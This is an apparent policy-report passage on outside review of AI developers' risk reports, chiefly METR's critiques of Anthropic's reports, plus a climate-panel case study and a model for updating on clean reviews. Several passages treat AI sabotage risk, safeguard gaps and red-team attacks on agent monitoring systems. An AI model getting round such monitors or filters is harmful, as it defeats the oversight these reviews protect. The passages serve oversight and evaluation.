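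METR picked out five claims and graded each for rigour, meaning whether the reasoning supported the claim, and for information, meaning whether the company had explained its evidence clearly. It also stated whether it agreed with the claim itself. These are the grades in the updated version:

| Claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
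| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such a model automating research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk would also be very low if all AI developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, it will need to write fuller reports | Sufficient | Not graded | Agree |

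METR therefore accepted the starting claim and the conclusion but was unsure that the conclusion followed from the claim. It had two objections to that inference.

A model could be dangerous without fully automating research, and a threat model that covers only full automation would miss this risk. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the overall direction. That is not full automation, but it could make AI progress far faster.

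Anthropic had also given no real argument for using AI research as the early proxy. If AI learned to automate some branch of biology first, a test based on AI research would give warning too late. METR thought the company was probably right, but wanted it to compare how close models come to human experts in each field, for instance with randomised trials. METR did not investigate this deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

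### What sixteen answers could show

The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

All 16 employees would have ticked that box whether they put the chance at 45% or 0.1%, so the survey would have looked equally reassuring either way. Anthropic wanted to show that a catastrophe was very unlikely, but its main evidence could not distinguish a remote chance from a nearly even one.

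Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic sent them direct messages and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It did not follow up with the employees who had given the reassuring answer.

One-sided checking of this kind can distort a count even when everyone is honest. Suppose 100 people take a survey and 20 of them believe a model has reached some threshold, but one person in ten misreads the question and ticks the opposite of what they think. Then 26 people tick "yes", eight of them by mistake. A company that checks only with those 26 will correct the eight mistakes and report 18, missing the two people who meant "yes" but ticked "no". The error here is small, but it always lowers the count. It grows if employees feel any pressure to change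 their answers. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong, so it graded this as a minor issue.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and the report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought it would be more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. In its original review, METR treated the miscount as a significant issue.

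The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to rule a stricter safety level in or out. The key question then appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who read it knew what answer their employer expected.

METR considered the small number of respondents a minor issue, which seems right. If the fifteen who answered were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, up to about 18% of the whole group could still have disagreed with them, at 95% confidence. A bigger sample would narrow that range, but it would still measure only what the staff believed. If the survey kept the same lowest answer option, 1,600 answers would leave the same gap between 0% and 50%.

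The staff's beliefs could also have been wrong. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and this experience made it doubt that people are well calibrated about AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time using a model could judge how much better it would perform with improved tools.

### Nine disagreements, two corrections

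METR graded each disagreement as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the key conclusion, and a critical issue probably affects the key conclusion. METR's original review raised nine issues.

| Disagreement | Grade | In the updated review |
|---|---|---|
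| AI could speed up research dangerously without automating it fully | Significant | Remains |
| Anthropic hasn't shown that AI research gives early warning for other fields | Significant | Remains |
| The lowest answer in the survey covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Remains |
| Staff may be poor judges of AI's effect on their work | Significant | Remains |
| The report counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Removed |
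| Anthropic followed up only with people who gave worrying answers | Minor | Remains |
| The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor | Remains |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Remains |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor | Removed |

METR dropped two of the nine because it expected Anthropic to clarify that one person had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest". Anthropic could make both corrections by editing a sentence. The other seven would have needed a new survey, more evidence or a longer argument.

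Correcting the miscount also removed METR's only significant complaint about how Anthropic had presented its evidence. Someone who reads only the updated review will see the information graded "sufficient" and may not realise that Anthropic had misdescribed its main piece of evidence until an outsider noticed.

For future surveys, METR recommended offering an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write a percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. It suggested that Anthropic track measures that might give earlier warning than a survey, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power and how much it spends on different parts of AI research.

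### Agreeing for other reasons

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic also privately gave METR details of how staff used the model, scores on a capability index and examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 made. This information helped, but METR still did not think it was enough.

METR's own measurements of the length of the software tasks the company's models could complete helped persuade it. So did the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science.

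How much the absence of reports proves depends on the danger. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody would have noticed and reported a model that could automate a whole field. Several months without a report then cut the odds that the model can do it to a tenth of what they were. A saboteur tries to avoid notice, so the chance of a report might be only 30%, and the same months without one would cut the odds of sabotage by only 30%. METR relied on the absence of incidents in both March and May, but that absence is much better evidence about automated research than about sabotage.

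METR's grades also reflect this outside evidence. METR graded no issue "critical", but wrote that it would have graded some of them critical if it had no other reasons to agree and Anthropic had not supplied enough further evidence. A minister who checked the review only for critical issues would find none, and could miss that METR thought the report's evidence inadequate. Two sets of grades would prevent this confusion, one for the argument as written and one for the conclusion given everything the reviewer knows.

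The distinction becomes important with the next model, because an unreleased model has no record of public use. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover. If the company used the same survey for that model, it would repeat the survey's flaws without the months of uneventful public use that provided reassurance about Opus 4.6.

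### Two reviews of the August report

According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI to "low" in August 2026 to allow for uncertainty after cybersecurity incidents, though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

The company also tried an unusual internal reviewer. It gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes the model produced a review that acknowledged its conflict of interest and called the section largely faithful to the record. The review also contained three criticisms:

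- One section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, although the report relied on it.
- Anthropic had removed every detail of an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an outline.

Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. It conceded that the first two deserved more attention than it had time to give them, but did not change the report. The model's review also revealed that senior staff had argued on both sides of the decision to raise the risk level, which an outsider could not have known from the finished report alone. Search on this scale is useful even if one doubts the model's judgement, because staff can check each criticism against the documents.

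Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the same section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

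METR had much more information when it returned to the topic of automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was part of a larger investigation for which Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a great deal of internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then.

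These two findings are compatible. A company sets an early-warning threshold to be crossed while the risk is still low and there is time to prepare. If the company doesn't notice when it crosses the threshold, the warning system has failed, even if no harm follows.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the test for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy from July 2026. The company meets the test when it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the work, not from more computing power or other resources. In August the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

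In its November investigation, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below two, and METR's baseline period differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. "Plausible" is therefore about the strongest word the public evidence supports. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, went further and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

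According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The finding is more credible because the reviewers changed their minds. Outsiders still can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Earlier that week, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The amendment came five days after METR's review, but the company was already close to making that statement, so the review may have hastened the announcement without causing it.

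### A gap in a section METR did not review

The February report also contained two sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR did not review them and said so in a footnote to its May review.

Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's biological-weapons filters, from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so the company's normal checks could not show that anything was wrong.

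After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another of its models search all the messages people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

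This is reassuring but leaves some doubt. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a place in such an exercise would have given them an excuse to ask about weapons. Suppose that 35 of the 378 exercise transcripts came from people with bad intentions. A random sample of 30 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Reading the other 348 would have been little work for a company of Anthropic's size.

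The February report had left out the feedback platforms as a place where misuse could happen. With hindsight, Anthropic decided that the risk from its models in February had been "low", not "very low". It also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

METR's reviews do not cover the chemical and biological sections of either report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside review of a risk report, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so. In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz thought the trust should at least ask for one next time.

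An outside review might well have missed the gap anyway. A reviewer who checks a report's claims will test the evidence that the filters work, and may never ask about a platform the report doesn't mention. Comparing the number of exchanges the company's models had in a month with the number the filters examined would have helped, though expertise in biology would not. Because 133 million exchanges went unfiltered over eleven months, the two monthly figures would have differed by about 12 million on average. A reviewer could ask for the same comparison for any safeguard that is supposed to cover all of a model's traffic.

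Outsiders can also find problems uninvited. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Publishing a risk report gives outsiders specific claims to check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained that the August edition left cyberattacks out of its main threat models, and that Anthropic several times conceded a version of one of his objections but kept its conclusion.

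### What the reviews changed

METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the overall level of risk in all five reviews from October 2025 to November 2026. Anthropic may have been right each time. But labels such as "low" also make agreement easy, because a reviewer who thinks the risk is three times as high as the developer does may still use the same word. If Anthropic and METR had each given a probability, readers could see whether they agreed or had only chosen the same label.

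When Anthropic did change its risk levels, it cited new facts about what had gone wrong rather than criticism of its written argument. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and corrected its February verdict on biological weapons after finding the gap in its filters.

The reviews more clearly affected how much confidence a reader should place in the reports. After May 2026, readers could see that "very low" depended heavily on a survey that could not detect a 40% chance, whereas earlier they might have taken it as the result of careful measurement.

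METR's objection about acceleration may also have had a lasting influence. In February Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate research. By July its policy had a threshold based on the speed of progress, which also covers partial automation, and this is the kind of change METR had argued for. But Anthropic also had its own reasons for wanting a new measure, since its clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

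None of these reviews came early enough to affect the release of the model it covered. METR's March and May reviews covered a model that was already in public use, and its November review appeared sixteen weeks after the date to which the August report applied. To influence a release, a reviewer would have to see the argument while the developer was still testing the model, and would therefore lack the evidence from public use that METR found so helpful.

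Because an internal team and an outsider review the same report, a developer could also estimate how many faults both have missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. Suppose the internal team finds 12 faults and the outsider finds nine, including six that the team also found. The outsider has found half of the faults the team found, so she has probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 18. Together the reviewers have found 15, so about three remain.

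The calculation works only if the two reviews are independent. METR received drafts of Anthropic's internal review, which probably helped it review more deeply but could also have steered it towards the same faults. The reviewers could work separately at first and exchange notes later, as Team A and Team B did with their drafts. Even then, the estimate would undercount faults that are hard for everyone to see. If both reviewers start from the same list of places where misuse could happen, they will both overlook a platform that isn't on it.

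## Who chooses the challengers, informs them and can silence them

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer, decided what evidence METR saw, and for most of 2026 could have stopped it from publishing. METR still found serious faults, and Anthropic let it describe them in public. Policymakers can't count on every developer to allow this. They need to know which parts of a review the developer controlled, because a reviewer can be independent in some respects but not others.

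### Six conditions

The first condition is that someone with no stake in the answer selects or at least approves the challengers. An organiser who wants a particular conclusion doesn't need anyone to lie if she can appoint people who already believe it, as the organisers of the 1976 panel on Soviet objectives did.

A reviewer who hopes for another contract has a financial reason not to be harsh. A reviewer who takes no fee may still hold back for fear of losing data, computing power, early access to models or the prospect of a job.

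Without access to evidence, even an honest and well-funded reviewer can only check whether an argument is consistent. Suppose the company in the invented chain ran 20 drills and its monitor failed in six. If the company chooses which ten drill records to hand over, it can hand over only successes, and the reviewer will see a failure rate of zero instead of 30% even though no record was falsified. The reviewer needs the full list of drills and the right to pick her own sample.

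She also needs enough time to do the work, and she must finish it before the decision it is supposed to inform.

The right to publish affects how strongly a favourable review supports a risk report. Suppose a sound report gets a favourable review 90% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. If every review is published, a favourable one multiplies the odds that the report is sound by 2.25. Suppose instead that the company can secretly commission three independent reviews and publish only a favourable one. An unsound report will get at least one favourable review 78% of the time and a sound one almost always, so the published review multiplies the odds by less than 1.3, even though the reader sees the same document.

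Finally, a named person must accept or reject each finding in writing, with reasons, by a fixed date. Israel's review office reportedly circulated its warnings before October 2023, but no one acted on them.

### What Anthropic's own policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The policy describes outside review of these reports as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures for it exist.

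A review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A public version is significantly redacted if its readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that judgement about redaction. The trust can also request a review of any report, in public or in private.

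A heavily redacted report on a weaker model therefore needs no outside review unless the trust asks for one, and the company decides whether a model is weaker. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold. Its next report, due by about February 2027, will probably need a review if it is significantly redacted. That review would have to cover every section, including the ones on biological weapons that METR left out, though Anthropic may divide them all among several reviewers.

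Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with its board and, since April 2026, has also needed the trust's approval. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead and have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company.

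The reviewers get the whole risk report, except what Anthropic must legally withhold. The company expects to "invest some time" in answering their questions, but the policy gives them no right to see the raw data behind the report or interview staff. In the invented chain, they would be guaranteed to see the 0.2 for step three, but not the drill records it came from.

The timing of outside review is weaker still, because the executives can currently decide without it. The chief executive and the responsible officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that step, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. The company hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board sees the report.

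Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must also judge whether the redactions reasonably balance the company's interests against the public's. The policy does not require Anthropic to reply to any of this. As another check, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and they can object if they think the public version omits too much.

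### From a veto to desks in the office

For the 2025 pilot, METR received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it could see what would be withheld from the public. METR (2026) examined five redactions in its March 2026 review of the next sabotage report. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR noted that one of these four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

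Checking redactions is useful, but a company can also leave evidence out of a report. Anthropic's February report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR did not examine whether leaving that material out was appropriate.

Anthropic also held a veto until the autumn. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company could have blocked their October review of the misalignment section or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, though the reviewers made minor changes to wording and method after hearing from it.

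The terms changed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and workspace. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that their access is roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and that the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

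The same report quotes Anthropic as giving up its veto. The company can still demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of how its models are built. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

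For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. The work began on 12 August, two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

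Anthropic's reason is serious, because if the evidence shows how to make AI research faster, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was investigating. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. A second opinion is most useful for evidence like this, but only people to whom Anthropic had given access could offer one.

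One disclosed detail shows why access matters. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public version matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which policymakers most needed to know about because the threshold was set at two.

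### Can METR check Anthropic?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company host a team of outside evaluators such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No." The essay appeared a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, but most of its argument is not about the veto.

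Gyges starts with personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks many at METR would fail the same test. Anthropic's policy bans such relationships for formal reviewers but doesn't mention friendship. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

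Gyges next criticises METR's funding. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of the leading ones, or at their direction. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and Gyges replies that these are worth cash. METR's rule also doesn't cover investors. Gyges points out that the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, have invested in Anthropic, and that $10 million of the foundation's money appears to have reached METR through a RAND programme. Gyges suspects this was intended from the start but admits to having no proof. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, so METR could probably survive the loss of a grant that size.

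Staffing is a more obvious problem. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. That was enough time to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but it would not be enough to confirm that every filter on every platform is switched on.

Gyges's last point is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. This is probably the strongest objection, since new donors and more staff wouldn't remove it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies promise to work with independent evaluators, so dropping them all would break a public pledge. But it could replace a troublesome evaluator with a friendlier one, and it already works with two others, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

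METR's record is the best reply to the charge that it is too friendly. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it told readers how much evidence the company had removed. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have done neither. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk level every time, so nobody knows how the arrangement would hold up if METR found a profitable model too dangerous to use. METR has also said that its early pilots with developers were not audits, so some of the criticism applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR's own claims.

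Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It instead shows the evidence to a few outsiders and lets them publish reasoned conclusions, which means the public has to trust the outsiders' judgement.

Cotra, giving her own views and not METR's, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that the public has to trust them less. Other scientists would then need to assume only that the investigators aren't lying. Competitors could copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the companies could join the debate. Readers could also tell a demanding evaluator from an overly friendly one, which would partly answer Gyges. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and lack of time make full openness impossible. For example, when METR investigated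 an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

The November assessment fell well short of that standard, though not by METR's choice. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had allowed the investigation at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Unlike METR, a legislature can compel a company to hand over documents. It can also hear sensitive evidence in private.

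### Other developers

Anthropic receives most of the published criticism of this kind partly because it has given access to the most critics. METR's publications list includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none of other developers' risk reports. A policymaker who ranked companies by the number of faults reviewers had found would rate the most open company as the worst.

METR has worked with other developers in narrower ways. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents could cause harm from inside the companies. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, could read their written reasoning, and gave each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish. METR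 wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. A joint report makes companies easier to compare, provided that METR names any company that withheld information.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders attack the systems that monitor their AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's system in March. In October, another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research, a safety research group. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both systems. Independence matters a little less in this work, because the company's engineers can repeat a successful attack whatever they think of the attacker. They can't check a judgement that the overall risk is "low" in the same way. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests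 matter as well as access.

### The Climate Working Group

In all these arrangements, companies invite the reviewers. In 2025, a US cabinet secretary appointed the challengers, and their work went directly into a regulatory decision.

The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, recruited five researchers known for disputing mainstream conclusions about the dangers of climate change. They were the climatologist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin, the economist Ross McKitrick, and John Christy and Roy Spencer, who study satellite temperature records. Koonin had publicly called for a red-team review of climate science in 2017. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took up the idea at the time, but the White House stopped it.

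Wright wrote in the foreword to the group's report that he had chosen the members for their rigour and honesty and had exerted no control over their conclusions. That may be true, but he had little need to control them, because none of the five was there to defend the mainstream assessments. In April 2025, as the group was starting work, the administration also dismissed the equivalent of Team A, the several hundred volunteers who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, the government's main review of climate change.

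The group began in early April and had to deliver a draft by 28 May. Its members acknowledged in their preface that they did not have time for a comprehensive review. They concentrated on subjects they thought recent assessments had played down or left out. That is a good brief for a red team, as long as readers treat the result as one side of an argument.

The EPA used the group's challenge before anyone outside the government could answer it. On 29 July the Energy Department published the report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, and opened it to public comment until 2 September. The same day, the EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 "endangerment finding", the determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which was the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. The agency's main arguments were legal, but it also made scientific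 ones and cited the group's draft to support them.

Scientists responded quickly. More than 85 of them, coordinated by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, submitted a review of over 400 pages that accused the group of misrepresenting research and using evidence selectively. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist whose work the group cited, complained that it had cast doubt on climate models by using a single figure from the supplement to one of his papers. The paper's main finding was that past models had predicted warming well.

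In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger. The academies took only about six weeks, so speed alone doesn't explain what went wrong with the Energy Department's report. They had a larger committee, and outside experts reviewed their draft before publication.

Some of the group's points had mainstream support, such as its criticism of studies that treat the most extreme emissions scenario as the likely future. A balanced panel could have separated these points from the weak ones before the EPA cited any of them.

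Two campaigning organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act requires government advisory committees to have a fairly balanced membership, hold open meetings and keep public records. The government argued that the group was exempt. Wright dissolved it in early September, while the case was under way. In January 2026 a federal judge, William Young, ruled that the department had broken the law. His ruling concerned how the department had set up and run the group, not who was right about the climate.

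The EPA rescinded the endangerment finding in February 2026. The group had helped to justify the proposal, but the EPA based its final decision on its reading of the Clean Air Act and said it was not relying on the group's report.

The group's defenders argued that official climate assessments had shut out dissent for years, that researchers who questioned them had suffered for it, and that the public deserved to hear the other side. If the institutions that write assessments choose only authors who already agree, they have the same selection problem as Wright's panel, and laboratory studies suggest they would benefit from sincere critics. But a second one-sided panel doesn't correct the first, because neither has to answer the other's arguments.

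At least three of the five had already taken part in a better exercise, a workshop that Koonin chaired in January 2014 for the American Physical Society, which was reconsidering its statement on climate change. Three of the invited experts broadly supported the mainstream view and three, including Christy and Curry, criticized it. They questioned each other's evidence for a day, and the society published the transcript.

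Even if the five had been right that the mainstream assessments exaggerated the danger, Wright would have gained from letting the other side name some of the members, because their agreement would have persuaded people whom his own appointees could not. Open meetings and records would have removed his opponents' grounds for a lawsuit. If the group had answered the comments before the EPA cited its work, it could have dropped its weakest claims and shown that the rest withstood criticism. These steps would also have exposed the group's errors if it was wrong, so an organiser can commit to taking them without knowing which side is right.

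A government could easily repeat the mistake with AI. One minister might appoint five people who think loss of control is a fantasy, give them eight weeks, and cite their draft while repealing a safety law. Another might appoint five who expect human extinction and use their draft to ban a technology. America's advisory-committee law would apply to either panel if it were federal, but not to a reviewer invited by a company. Anthropic's trust provides part of the same check when it approves the choice of such reviewers. The trust could also ask for a written reply to each finding before the company's executives approve the next report.

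## How far a challenge should move an estimate, and how it reaches policy

Suppose a threat model puts a risk at 2%, and an independent red team with good access to the evidence tells a minister that it found no serious flaws in the model. How much this should reassure her depends on how likely the team was to find a serious flaw if there was one, and reviewers rarely report that probability.

### When the challengers find nothing

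Call the chance of a serious flaw before the review p, and the chance that the team would find it d. Assume that the team never reports a flaw that isn't there. A clean review then happens either because the threat model is sound, with probability 1 − p, or because the team missed a flaw, with probability p(1 − d). These add up to 1 − pd, so the chance of a flaw after a clean review is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

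If a threat model has a 40% chance of containing a serious flaw before the challenge, and the team would find half of all serious flaws, that chance falls to 25% (0.2 / 0.8) when the team finds none. If the team would find only one in ten, it falls to 37.5% (0.36 / 0.96), so the minister has learned almost nothing.

| Chance of a flaw before the review | After a clean review, d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
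|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | 37.5% | 25% | 6% |
| 70% | 68% | 54% | 19% |

The developer's record gives a rough value for p. If two of its last five risk reports turned out to contain a serious mistake, 40% is a reasonable starting point for the next one, though five reports is a very small sample.

The minister also has to turn the chance of a flaw into an estimate of risk. Suppose the risk is 2% if the threat model is sound and 10% if it has a serious flaw. Before the review, her estimate should be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 5.2%. A clean review lowers it to 4% if d is 0.5, but only to 5% if d is 0.1. In both cases, her estimate should stay above the 2% printed in the document.

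More reviews help if they are independent. Four clean reviews by separate teams, each with a d of 0.5, would cut the chance of a flaw from 40% to 4%. But teams that read the same document and trained in the same field tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be higher.

### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

An organiser can estimate d by hiding errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers find. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial of this method with 607 peer reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received the same three papers. The researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to each paper.

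The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The first result gives a d, the chance that a review catches an existing flaw, of about 0.29. At that rate, a review that found nothing would lower a 40% chance of a flaw only to 32%.

Some of the reviewers had training, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in other studies that planted errors for reviewers to find, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

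*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. This is some evidence against the objection that planted errors are unusually hard to spot.

The value of d also depends on the kind of error. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial were best at spotting biased assignment of patients to groups, and were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. Reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper found more errors than those who didn't, so a developer that keeps inviting back its most favorable reviewers may be choosing the ones who find the fewest errors.

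These figures don't transfer directly to AI. A team that spends weeks on a risk report and can question the developer's staff should find more than a journal's reviewer does. On the other hand, the worst flaw in a threat model may be something its authors left out, which is harder to see than a mistake on the page. An organiser could measure this directly:

1. Someone outside both teams makes a copy of the threat model, puts ten serious errors in it and seals a list of them.
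2. The errors cover different weaknesses. One might misreport a drill, another might treat two safeguards as independent when both rely on the same monitor, and a third might delete a genuine pathway.
3. The challengers review the copy, knowing that it contains planted errors but not how many.
4. The organiser opens the list, counts the planted errors they found, and passes their other findings to the developer.

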